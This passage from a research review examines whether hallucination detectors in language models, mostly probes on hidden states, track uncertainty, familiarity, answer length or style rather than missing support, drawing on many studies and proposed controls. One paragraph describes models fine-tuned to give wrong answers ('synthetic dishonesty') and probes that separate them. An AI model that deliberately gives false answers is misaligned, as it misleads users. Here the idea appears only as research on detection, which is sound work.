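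The correlations differed by subject, which the average does not show. When Qwen3.5-9B learned from medical questions, its predictions on new medical topics correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

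Yax and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training data. The untrained type of multiplication lies between types of arithmetic the model was trained on, while ophthalmology is a separate subject. In support of this, models trained on arithmetic switched to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine. Those trained on science or medicine tracked it on every dataset.

The researchers also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its nearest training questions, using a separate model that places similar texts close together. The further away a question was, the more closely the prediction matched consistency rather than accuracy (r = 0.49).

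The order of learning supports the same conclusion. Consistency tracking appeared early in training. On science and medicine, predictions for the training questions later matched accuracy almost perfectly, but predictions for new topics did not. Yax and colleagues suggest that the model learns its own success rate on particular kinds of questions, as an outside observer might, and that this knowledge does not carry over to other kinds.

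Information about consistency is present well before the output. The first probe read the last layer, whose hidden state directly determines the probabilities of the options, so it could have copied consistency from the output. The researchers therefore repeated the training with a probe in the middle of the network. Its predictions were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.73, but they still tracked consistency. On arithmetic, the advantage of accuracy over consistency nearly vanished.

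If the same holds for error detectors in general, a probe trained on invented entities should rely mostly on uncertainty when applied to mathematics. It might not, because the probe of Obeso and colleagues reads the answer as the model writes it and so could detect something about a particular claim, while the probes here see only the question. LoRA also changes the model. And Yax and colleagues compare two correlations, so the predictions may still contain some information about accuracy among questions with equal consistency. For Qwen on medical questions, the predictions have a correlation of 0.94 with consistency, which leaves about 12% of their variation linearly unexplained, and some of that could be related to accuracy.

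Yax and colleagues also argue more generally that a model has no access to the truth and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Both beliefs would then produce the same internal signal, and no probe could tell them apart. This argument is plausible for misconceptions absorbed from training text, but less convincing when a model repeats a wrong answer despite having the information to correct it.

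### What counts as a confident error

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues looked for errors of exactly that kind in *HACK* (2025). They classified errors by whether the model knew the right answer and how certain it was of the wrong one. To establish that the model knew an answer, they selected trivia questions it consistently answered correctly when asked directly. They then put the same questions in other ordinary prompts and collected the wrong answers.

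Some of these wrong answers came with high certainty, at rates between 9% and 43%. These errors test the shared-representation explanation better than popular misconceptions do, because the model can produce the right answer and so evidently has information that contradicts the wrong one.

Several methods for reducing hallucinations did well on average but failed disproportionately on these errors. A method that used probes trained specifically on them did 1 to 5% better than general-purpose methods. This modest gain suggests that a probe can learn something about such errors, but because the probes were trained on them, it isn't evidence of transfer.

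*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses a related test. The researchers rephrased each question, varied the instructions and changed the decoding settings. If a wrong answer became right under any of these conditions, they called it a semantic illusion. If it stayed wrong and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. (Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite, an error that changes with the random seed.) If it stayed wrong but the model sometimes expressed doubt, such as by saying "I don't know", they put it in a separate group. The labels depend on how many conditions the researchers try, since one more paraphrase can turn a confabulation into an illusion but not the reverse.

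In a comparison of 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors gave higher scores to expressed doubt than to either kind of hallucination, so they were best at finding errors that a reader could already see. For confabulations, signals from hidden states were more informative than signals from the output, which is some evidence that hidden states contain more than output uncertainty. But "confident" in this study means only that the model expresses no doubt in words. Its token probabilities may still be spread widely, so a probe could be detecting uncertainty that the wording doesn't show.

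In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured a model's confidence in an answer by how often it repeated that answer across samples. They asked three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, taking one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each. They then derived a direction in the models' hidden states that separates questions with at least one right answer among the six from questions with none. Pushing hidden states along this direction, towards the questions with no right answer, raised the refusal rate by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors that the samples rarely repeated, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors that at least four of the five samples repeated.

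The direction may therefore mostly represent uncertainty, even though the labels recorded whether a right answer was available. It may instead represent missing knowledge in both cases, and the model may need a stronger intervention before it drops a confident answer.

### Probes that catch confident errors on a new dataset

The best evidence that uncertainty is not the whole explanation comes from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They tested four models on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the greedy answer. They trained small neural networks on hidden states from one dataset and tested them on the other, with only self-consistent errors as the wrong answers.

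The ranges across the four models and two datasets were:

| Detector | AUC on self-consistent errors | AUC on other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Tan and colleagues stress that all the detectors did worse on self-consistent errors. For transfer, it matters more that probes trained on the other dataset beat both measures of uncertainty on these errors in every combination of model and dataset. A probe that detected only semantic entropy would have scored near or below chance.

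Most of the AUCs for semantic entropy are below 0.5, which means that the self-consistent errors were on average more consistent than the right answers. A probe trained on such data could have done better by learning to treat high confidence as a sign of error. But this would not fully explain the probes' scores, because reversing semantic entropy gives an AUC of at most 0.64, for Mistral on SciQ, where the transferred probe scored 0.78.

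Agreement across the 15 samples also does not guarantee that the model was certain. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers even more likely. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, this temperature raises the first to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. The chance that all 15 samples match the greedy answer is then 0.94^15, or about 40%. The model could therefore be quite uncertain about some errors that count as self-consistent, and a probe might detect that uncertainty more precisely than the average token probability does.

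Even so, the probes' lead is large and regular enough that they probably detect something besides uncertainty. Adding hidden states from a second model improved the transferred probes further, to between 0.79 and 0.88, probably because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

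Confident errors also make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. In the Qwen and Llama families, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size, while other errors became much rarer. A detector that depends on uncertainty would therefore miss a larger share of the errors in larger models.

However, the transfer was between two sets of factual questions, not from invented entities to mathematics. A probe could succeed on both by detecting subjects the model knows poorly, and a model can be consistently wrong about an obscure subject without showing any uncertainty.

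## Familiarity, popularity and rare tokens

A detector could also catch errors by responding to unfamiliar material. But a token, a subject or a claim can be unfamiliar when the other two are familiar. The name Eyjafjallajökull contains unusual letter sequences, but the volcano became famous when its eruption grounded flights across Europe in 2010, and a model can easily recall that it is in Iceland. Great Snoring is a little-known English village whose name consists of two ordinary words, and a model may well recall that it is in Norfolk. A question about what Barack Obama had for lunch on 3 March 1994 involves a very famous person and no rare words, but a model almost certainly never learned the answer.

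Only the third case is about support. Rare tokens and obscure subjects make a lack of support more likely, but a detector that responded to them would be responding to a confound. Rarity and popularity are also easier to measure than support. Researchers can count how often a sequence of tokens occurs in a large body of text, and they usually estimate a subject's popularity from Wikipedia page views. To find out what a model can recall, they have to question it or intervene in its computation.

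### How well popularity predicts errors

The link between popularity and errors varies a great deal between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 subjects into three groups by how many statements Wikidata, a public database of facts, contains about each. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the relevant facts for the least popular group and 39% for the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct rose only from 76% to 79%. A detector that used only a subject's popularity would therefore do poorly at finding errors in GPT-5.4's statements. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of correct statements rose more, from 51% to 63%.

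*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no link between how common a medical concept is and how often models invent a code for it when matching terms to a standard medical vocabulary. The correlation was −0.04, which accounts for about 0.15% of the variation. The concept frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, though, and may differ from those in the models' training data.

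A linear probe also outperformed popularity in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026). The probe read Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state before the answer began. It separated, with an AUC of 0.95, questions the model could answer from questions it got wrong in all eight attempts. Popularity alone scored at most 0.60, and question length at most 0.58.

Obscurity also doesn't seem to explain which errors a model repeats. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) used popularity to predict which hallucinations on PopQA stayed highly consistent, and the AUC was 0.41, slightly worse than guessing.

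A probe can predict errors from a question's subject area as well as from the individual subject. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that makes more mistakes on history questions. A classifier could learn to flag every history question, including an easy one about Abraham Lincoln.

### Blocking attention from the subject

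Popularity did much better in a study by Cheang and colleagues, but only for one kind of error. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata. Llama answered 3,506 of the 12,293 questions correctly.

To sort the wrong answers, Cheang and colleagues processed each question again while blocking attention from the tokens of the person's name. Later positions could then no longer draw on what the model had retrieved about that person. The researchers compared the output probabilities with and without the block, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

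JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and M is their average. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and ln 2, or 0.69, if they have no outcomes in common. Suppose the model gives one name a probability of 0.8 normally and 0.1 with the name blocked. If we treat all other outcomes as one, the divergence is 0.28. If the probability instead falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the divergence is 0.002.

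The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers, and 1,406 of Llama's wrong answers exceeded it. Cheang and colleagues call these associated hallucinations, because the model relied on something it had learned about the person, as in the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago. The other 7,381 were unassociated hallucinations, which were largely detached from the name, like the guessed birthplace of Brenda Johnston. The boundary is rough, because many correct answers must also fall below the average. Some unassociated hallucinations therefore depend on the name as much as those correct answers do.

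Detached errors were most common in answers about obscure people. For the people with the fewest page views, 94% of answers were detached errors, 1% were association-driven errors and 5% were correct. For those with the most page views, 34% were detached errors, 14% were association-driven errors and 52% were correct. Detached errors were therefore more than twice as common as association-driven ones even for the best-known people.

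The hidden states showed a similar split. By layer 25 of Llama's 32 layers, their average cosine similarity was about 0.2 among correct answers and among association-driven errors, but about 0.5 among detached errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that when a model adds little information about the person, the hidden state stays close to what the question's template produces.

### Recall or truth?

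They then trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. The AUCs for Llama are averages over five random splits, except for the last row, which comes from a separate test with five sampled answers per question:

| Detector | Detached errors | Association-driven errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
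| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The probes do well when the model has little to recall and much worse when it recalls something misleading. This was true even of the second group of probes, which had 1,000 association-driven errors to learn from. If the probes detected falsehood, the reason for a false answer should not matter much. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

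This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not separate recall from uncertainty. The answer's probability shows the same pattern as popularity, and detached errors also had higher entropy. The sorting method may contribute to this, because a distribution that strongly favours one answer can change more when the name is blocked.

The best probe's small advantage over popularity on association-driven errors matters because the obscurity of a name cannot explain it. The shared-representation explanation requires some signal that still separates wrong from right answers when recall is equally strong, and the probe's AUC of 0.69 is consistent with such a signal. The advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% interval is 0.66 to 0.72 for the best probe and 0.47 to 0.49 for popularity. It is less certain for Mistral, where the best probe scored 0.63 and the paper gives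 popularity's score as 0.52 in one place and 0.57 in another.

However, the surplus could have sources other than a representation of support. Some of it could be uncertainty that the answer's probability misses, since agreement among samples scored 0.62. Some could also come from recognising the kind of question. For example, a probe would gain from recognising questions about mothers if association-driven errors were more often about mothers than correct answers were.

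These results also show that an average can hide large differences between kinds of error. The AUC for a mixed set of errors is the weighted average of the AUCs for each kind. If each probe handled its own kind, a test set with equal numbers of both would give (0.93 + 0.69)/2 = 0.81, close to the roughly 0.8 that Cheang and colleagues report for mixed errors. A test set of obscure people would contain mostly detached errors and make the same detector look excellent.

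### Refusal training as a transfer test

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to detached errors. They paired 1,000 of these questions with refusals, and kept the model's original answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. After training, the model refused 82% of new questions that had led to detached errors and 28% of questions that had led to association-driven errors.

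The model refused 28% of the questions with association-driven errors, but it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so the 28% is not evidence of transfer. If each refusal counts as a flag, the AUC is (1 + 0.82 − 0.295)/2 = 0.76 for detached errors and (1 + 0.28 − 0.295)/2 = 0.49 for association-driven ones. With 200 questions of each kind, the difference between 28% and 29.5% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the test could have missed a few points of transfer but not a large effect.

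This comparison is better controlled than most transfer tests between datasets, because the question templates and the source of the subjects stayed the same. Transfer disappeared when only the kind of error changed. Training on association-driven errors did little better, with the model refusing only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors and 23.5% of those that had led to detached errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of association-driven errors, which have little common pattern to learn because each draws on information about a different person.

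### Unknown people with familiar names

An unknown person need not have an unusual name, and Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this to control for rare tokens in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, then asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 of the people in them and of 2,000 new people. They created each new person by changing only the middle name of a known one, so the new people could not be identified by an unfamiliar first name or surname. They counted any answer about a new person as a hallucination.

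The researchers also controlled how strongly surnames predicted birthplaces. When there was no link, some detectors worked well, so they did not need a strange-looking surname. Detection got worse as the link grew stronger. When the surname determined the birthplace 90% of the time, most methods failed, including linear probes.

It is debatable whether these answers lack support. If nine in ten people with a surname come from one city, that city is a reasonable guess for a stranger with that surname. The model has evidence for the guess, but not enough to state it as fact. A perfect detector of missing support might therefore give such an answer a fairly low score.

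Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested existing models on SimpleQA, a set of real, short factual questions. They measured how closely a question's subjects were associated with the model's answer by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. A model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The association between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.079, compared with 0.010 for the right one. On the 20% of questions with the strongest associations, most detectors did barely better than guessing.

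A wrong answer's fame alone does not produce this effect. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists made fewer mistakes when the wrong one was more famous. The answer's association with the question probably matters more than its fame.

### When the wording is unfamiliar

A statement about a familiar fact can still have unfamiliar wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured unfamiliarity by average perplexity. For a model with public training data, perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often the statements' six-word sequences occurred in that data, so it is a reasonable substitute for counting them.

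The researchers trained new probes on every altered version of the data. A lower AUC therefore means that the hidden states hold less usable information about truth, whereas a probe trained only on the original statements might simply have stopped fitting. On the simplest dataset, probes for Llama-3.1-8B started at 0.96 or higher, and the AUC fell as perplexity rose. These are the slopes for the non-linear probe, where a more negative number means a steeper fall:

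| Dataset | Slope for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | −0.43 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.46 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | −0.77 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −1.76 |

Models differed at least as much, with slopes on the simple statements ranging from −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B to −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B. Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardized, but a fully standardized slope with a single predictor cannot go below −1. The slopes are therefore useful for ranking datasets and models, but they don't measure how much AUC was lost.

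Unfamiliarity does not account for all of this. Translation lowered the AUC sharply with no measurable rise in perplexity, and the MMLU topics with the most familiar wording were not the most robust. Typos and stray punctuation also make a statement harder for a model to interpret, and it has to interpret the statement correctly to judge whether it is true.

A model might need familiar wording to work out whether a statement is true, in which case the probe would still be detecting truth. Or the probe might detect the familiarity itself, because a sentence like "Paris is in France" appears in training text far more often than "Paris is in Spain". The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since rewording would lower the AUC either way.

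Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on the second possibility in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Across 21 models, the words in true statements were more predictable on average than those in false ones, so familiarity could help a truth probe. They also compared statements about well-known fictional things, such as Bikini Bottom, the undersea city in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with statements about made-up names like "Eustapor". The two groups had similar two-letter sequences, so they differed mainly in how likely the models were to have seen the subjects.

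Dies and colleagues retrained truth probes with one group or the other labelled as true, then counted how many real truths the probes no longer accepted. The typical loss was below 8% in every subject area, even with the made-up names. A probe that relied mainly on familiarity should have lost more. But this is weak evidence against such reliance, because retraining can give a probe a new direction that fits both the real truths and the made-up ones. The models' own answers were much less stable. With 100 statements about made-up cities in the prompt, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities, compared with 27% when the cities came from fiction.

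### How familiarity could reach mathematics

Mathematics problems rarely have a named subject, but their numbers, notation or type can be unfamiliar. A model has probably seen 24 × 7 more often than 23 × 7, and x² = 9 more often than ξ² = 9. Haller and colleagues cite work by Razeghi and others, who found that models reason better about numbers when their training data covers the prompt better. A competition problem may also combine standard steps in a way that is rare in training data.

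Unfamiliar problems could produce more errors, but that alone would not explain why the detector transfers. The model would also have to encode an unusual number or problem type along roughly the same direction as an unknown name. Some models have features that distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones, but there is no clear reason for these features to respond to a calculation.

The distinction between detached and association-driven errors also carries over poorly to arithmetic. A wrong product, such as 418 for 17 × 24, depends heavily on both numbers, just as the right one would, so blocking attention from the numbers should change the output a lot. The sorting method would probably class many wrong calculations as association-driven, the kind detectors mostly miss.

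A probe that had only learned to detect answers detached from their subject should do badly on mathematics, yet the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues scored about 0.85 on MATH. Some of the wrong solutions may have contained guesses that had little to do with the problem. If they didn't, the probe must also have been detecting something else, and uncertainty is an obvious candidate.

### Matching and swapping

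The simplest control is to match each wrong answer with a right one whose subject has similar page views and whose rarest token is about equally frequent, then check which of the two the detector scores higher. In mathematics, the pair would share a problem type and difficulty and contain similarly common numbers. Page views only roughly indicate what was in a model's training data, so matching on them leaves some differences in familiarity, just as matching on a noisy measure of uncertainty leaves some differences in uncertainty.

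Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question avoids this problem, though the words in the attempts can still differ in familiarity. Kirin made this comparison with logic puzzles.

Swapping entities is a more direct test. It deliberately creates the combinations that are scarce in ordinary data, namely true claims about rare subjects and false claims about common ones. Suppose a detector gives these average scores (the numbers are invented):

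| Subject | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Little known | 0.55 | 0.80 |

If a dataset contained only true claims about well-known subjects and false claims about little-known ones, the gap in score between true and false claims would be 0.65. The full table shows that only 0.25 of this gap comes from falsehood, while 0.40 comes from obscurity. A detector that responded only to familiarity would give the true and false claims in each row the same score.

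The rare but correct entities must be ones the model can recall. If it can't recall them, even a true claim about them is unsupported, and a high score would be appropriate. This matters for the probe of Obeso and colleagues. Its training labels treated unverifiable claims as errors, so it may have learned to flag obscure subjects in general.

The common but wrong entities should include some that are strongly associated with the subject and some that are weakly associated with it. "Obama was born in Chicago" and "Obama was born in Denver" are both false and name well-known cities, but Chicago is more strongly associated with Obama. A detector of unfamiliar names should flag neither, a detector of detached answers should flag only Denver, and a good detector of missing support should flag both. Since the researcher chooses the words here, a detector could also catch the false claims by their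 low token probability, so the test has to control for that too.

Existing studies have run only parts of this programme. The balanced labels of Bhandari and colleagues prevent a linear probe from succeeding through popularity alone, just as they do with length. Their best linear probes, trained on TriviaQA, still reached AUCs between 0.56 and 0.67 on the little-known subjects of PopQA. But the models often asked for clarification when PopQA's names were ambiguous, and the scoring counted these requests as wrong answers, so a probe could have gained some of its AUC by detecting them.

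The same study suggests that the probe uses more than one signal. Bhandari and colleagues kept only the 64 main directions of variation in Gemma-2-2b's hidden states and retrained their non-linear probe. The probe kept 85% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, its result on PopQA was no longer distinguishable from chance. Much of the information that helps the probe with little-known subjects therefore lies outside the directions that are enough for better-known ones.

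No published study seems to have tested an error detector by swapping in both rare but correct entities and common but wrong ones. Nor does any study seem to have matched examples on popularity or number frequency when testing transfer from invented entities to mathematics. The swap test would be fairly easy to run in mathematics. A researcher could take solutions that the model gets right, replace x with ξ or a common number with a rarer one that is equally easy to work with, and keep only the cases where the model still gets the right answer. If the detector's score rose on these cases, it would be responding to unfamiliar symbols.

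## Length, style and labelling: signals in the text itself

Wrong answers in mathematics are often longer than right ones, if only because harder problems take more steps. Obeso and colleagues scored each MATH solution by its highest-scoring token, which tends to give longer solutions higher scores. If every token has an independent 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, whether or not the answer is right, the highest score exceeds the threshold in 18% of 200-token answers (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) and 55% of 800-token answers (1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰). A detector with no information about errors could therefore seem to transfer to mathematics.

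### How much transfer could length create?

The effect on the AUC has a simple form if token scores are independent and unrelated to truth. Take all the tokens of one wrong and one right answer together. The highest score is equally likely to fall on any of them, so the wrong answer gets it with probability

AUC = n_wrong / (n_wrong + n_right)

where n is the number of tokens in each answer. If wrong answers have 800 tokens and right ones 200, the AUC is 0.80. With 300 and 200 tokens, it is 0.60. To reach the linear probe's AUC of about 0.85 on MATH through length alone, wrong solutions would have to be about six times as long as right ones. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could still supply part of the AUC.

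The formula applies to any detector, so token entropy should gain as much from length as the probe does. Obeso and colleagues also scored token entropy by its highest value, but token entropy did worse than the linear probe on both models. If the formula's assumptions hold, length can't explain the gaps between the two detectors.

The assumptions may not hold. Entropy tends to peak where a model could phrase something in many ways, such as the opening words of a solution, and a long solution has only one opening. Length would therefore add less to token entropy than to the probe's score. The probe may also give higher scores to later tokens. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites two studies that found more factual errors in the later parts of long texts, although another found no more hallucinations in longer descriptions. If errors in the training answers of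 Obeso and colleagues also came late, the probe could have learned to associate late positions with errors, and long solutions have more late positions.

Length could have a similar effect within the factual answers, because an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Half of the entity spans had five tokens or fewer, and about a tenth had more than 13. By the formula, a 13-token span would outscore a five-token span 72% of the time even if the probe had learned nothing.

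### Length as a baseline in other benchmarks

Length and error are linked in many benchmarks. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers were longer and varied more in length, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, 27% of the shortest fifth of one model's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. The same study found that its uncertainty measures did not consistently depend on length, so a detector can work on such data without relying on length.

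Part of the link between length and error comes from how researchers count errors. If one wrong claim makes a whole answer count as hallucinated, and each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, then 23% of answers with five claims will count as hallucinated, and 79% of those with 30 claims. MATH labels depend only on the final answer, so this applies less directly there, although each extra step is another chance to go wrong.

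Length is a weaker predictor of errors when all the answers are short. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of model-written answers about chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.782. On targeted questions, whose answers were all about equally short, the AUC was 0.449. A probe that relied on length could therefore transfer well between two sets of long answers but fail on short ones, which might look like a difference between types of error.

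### Comparing answers of equal length

The usual way to control for length, as for entropy, is to compare answers only within narrow bands. Rathmayr and colleagues did this for their probe on RAGTruth, where length alone scored 0.664 on the test set. When they compared answers only within tenths of the length distribution, the probe's AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains very little of its success. Their probe also averages hidden states over the answer instead of taking a maximum, which already removes the length effect in the formula.

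In RAGTruth, length predicted errors in answers to questions (0.712) but not in summaries (0.515) or data descriptions (0.482). The probe did about as well on data descriptions as on answers to questions, so it can't depend much on length.

Each length band has to be narrow. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.955 to 0.980 for its detector within four bands. But the top band ran from 174 to 854 characters, so one answer could be almost five times as long as another. Among the longest tenth of answers, the detector's AUC was 0.865, but that group had only 31 answers, so the figure is too uncertain to show a real decline.

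Neither study tested transfer to mathematics. For MATH, the best version of the control would compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem that are also similar in length. An easier check is to correct each maximum for the number of tokens. If one token in 1,000 in right solutions scores above some value, chance alone would produce a peak that high in 55% of 800-token solutions but only 5% of 50-token solutions.

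### Two paraphrase tests with opposite results

A probe that passes a length control may still respond to style. Right and wrong answers can differ in tone, sentence structure or typical words, especially when people or other models wrote them for a dataset. If a probe detects such differences, its scores should change when an answer is reworded without changing whether it is true. Two studies tested this and got very different results.

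*The Confidence Manifold* used right and wrong answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions. Each answer appeared in its original form and with each of four fixed openings: "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," and "Simply put,". A probe on Qwen2-7B trained on the original answers to some questions scored 0.926 on the altered answers to other questions.

The paper compares this figure with 0.998 on the training answers and reports a drop of about 7%. But most of that drop comes from the new questions. Similar probes on the same model scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on unaltered answers to new questions, so the added openings had almost no effect. This is unsurprising, because the words of the answer stayed the same and the probe read the last token, well after the opening. If wrong answers had a recognisable style, they kept it, so the test doesn't rule out that the probe relies on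 style.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained probes to tell the two versions' hidden states apart. Zolfaghari calls the result "synthetic dishonesty", because the second version learned to give wrong answers without necessarily knowing the right ones. The probes reached AUCs of at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA. Zolfaghari then reworded 106 questions by replacing words, by changing the sentence structure, and by translating them into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on the reworded questions.

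| | *The Confidence Manifold* | Zolfaghari |
|---|---|---|
| Text that changed | The answer, through a fixed opening | The question, through real rewording |
| What the probe separates | Right and wrong answers, in one model | Two versions of a model, trained on right or wrong answers |
| AUC with original wording | 0.91–0.94 | At least 0.9997 |
| AUC with new wording | 0.926 | 0.52–0.59 |

Zolfaghari concludes that the probe's direction depends heavily on how the questions are phrased. But the same kind of probe transferred almost perfectly to MMLU, with AUCs of at least 0.993 for four of the five models. MMLU questions differ from TruthfulQA questions far more than paraphrases do, so a probe that depended on exact phrasing should have failed there too.

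The probe may mostly recognise which version of the model produced a hidden state. Zolfaghari tested this by fine-tuning pairs of models on random data unrelated to right and wrong answers. Probes could tell the models in each pair apart with AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00, so fine-tuning leaves a strong trace of its own. This trace could help explain the probe's success on MMLU, but not its failure on paraphrases, where the trace should also be present.

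The failure may be partly technical. Zolfaghari warns that the models in the paraphrase test may have had different fine-tuning settings from those in the main experiment, after the original computing environment was lost. The near-perfect AUC and the near-chance AUC may therefore come from different models. Length does not explain the high original scores, since a classifier that used only length scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

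Neither study reworded the answers themselves, which is the change most relevant to an error detector. A better test would have one model rewrite both right and wrong solutions in the same style, keeping every claim and every mistake, and then check whether the probe still ranked the wrong solutions higher. A small drop in AUC would be hard to interpret, because unfamiliar wording can also make it harder for a model to judge a claim. If the probe kept most of its AUC, that would be evidence that it does not rely mainly on style.

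### Letting a different model read the text

Rewriting also separates the model that wrote an answer (the writer) from the model whose hidden states the probe uses (the reader). Researchers can separate the two without changing a word by running the finished text through a second model and training a probe on that model's hidden states. If the writer gave 1978 and 1987 similar probabilities and then output 1987, the reader receives only "1987".

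Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of their five models on that model's own answers, then tested it on the other models' answers. The AUCs were mostly within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model reading its own text. The source of the training text also mattered little. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers scored within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own.

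Larger readers did better on every writer's text, and text from smaller writers was easier to judge. Both patterns suggest that what the reader has learned matters. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large writer may generate correct facts that a small reader hasn't learned, so the reader can't distinguish them from fabricated ones. The larger readers also had more trainable LoRA weights, which may account for some of their advantage.

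Rathmayr and colleagues went further in separating the model that reads the text from the model that wrote it. Their reader models judged text from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose hidden states are not public. With Qwen2.5-14B as the reader, the linear probe scored 0.811 on GPT-4's answers and 0.824 on GPT-3.5's. On answers from four open-weight models, it scored between 0.842 and 0.916.

A probe might also gain from recognising the style of the model that wrote an answer. In this dataset, 9% of GPT-4's answers contained hallucinations, compared with 56% of Mistral-7B's, so a probe that only recognised Mistral's prose would rank many answers correctly. The pooled AUC was 0.894, but it fell to an average of 0.857 when Rathmayr and colleagues calculated it separately for each model's answers. That drop is almost three times the drop from controlling for length. Most of the probe's success remains,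 but tests of transfer that pool answers from several models should report both the pooled AUC and the average within each model.

A reader can sometimes even do better than the writer. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers to find the token where a hallucination begins. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events better than AUC does. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that actually begin a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucination-starting tokens that the classifier flags. Random guessing would score 0.005 on their test set of answers by Mistral-7B.

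With Gupta and Buscaldi's best classifier for this task, the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B scored 0.242 when reading Mistral's text, and Mistral itself scored 0.221. With a simple classifier that classified each token separately, Mistral scored higher, at 0.172 to SmolLM2's 0.130. Neither lead means much, because the test set had only 57 beginnings and each classifier was trained once. But the results show that a model can find some of these errors without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text.

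Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?*, had Gemma 2 models read texts whose last sentence might not be supported by what came before. Some were news summaries, and others were short stories that ended in a contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut. A linear probe beat detectors based on word overlap, named entities, similarity of meaning and attention by 5 to 27 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall. On the contradictory stories, the probe on the largest model reached an F1 of 0.84. The haircut sentence is normal on its own, so style alone is unlikely to explain that result.

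All these studies train a new probe for each model that reads the text. Moving a probe's weights to another model usually fails because models arrange their hidden states differently. *The Confidence Manifold* found that a probe trained on GPT-2 had an AUC of 0.59 on the hidden states of GPT-2-Medium, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium itself. The AUC was 0.50 for a GPT-2-Medium probe on GPT-2, and 0.44 to 0.48 between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B. We can't infer from these failures whether the models represent support.

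### What a second reader can rule out

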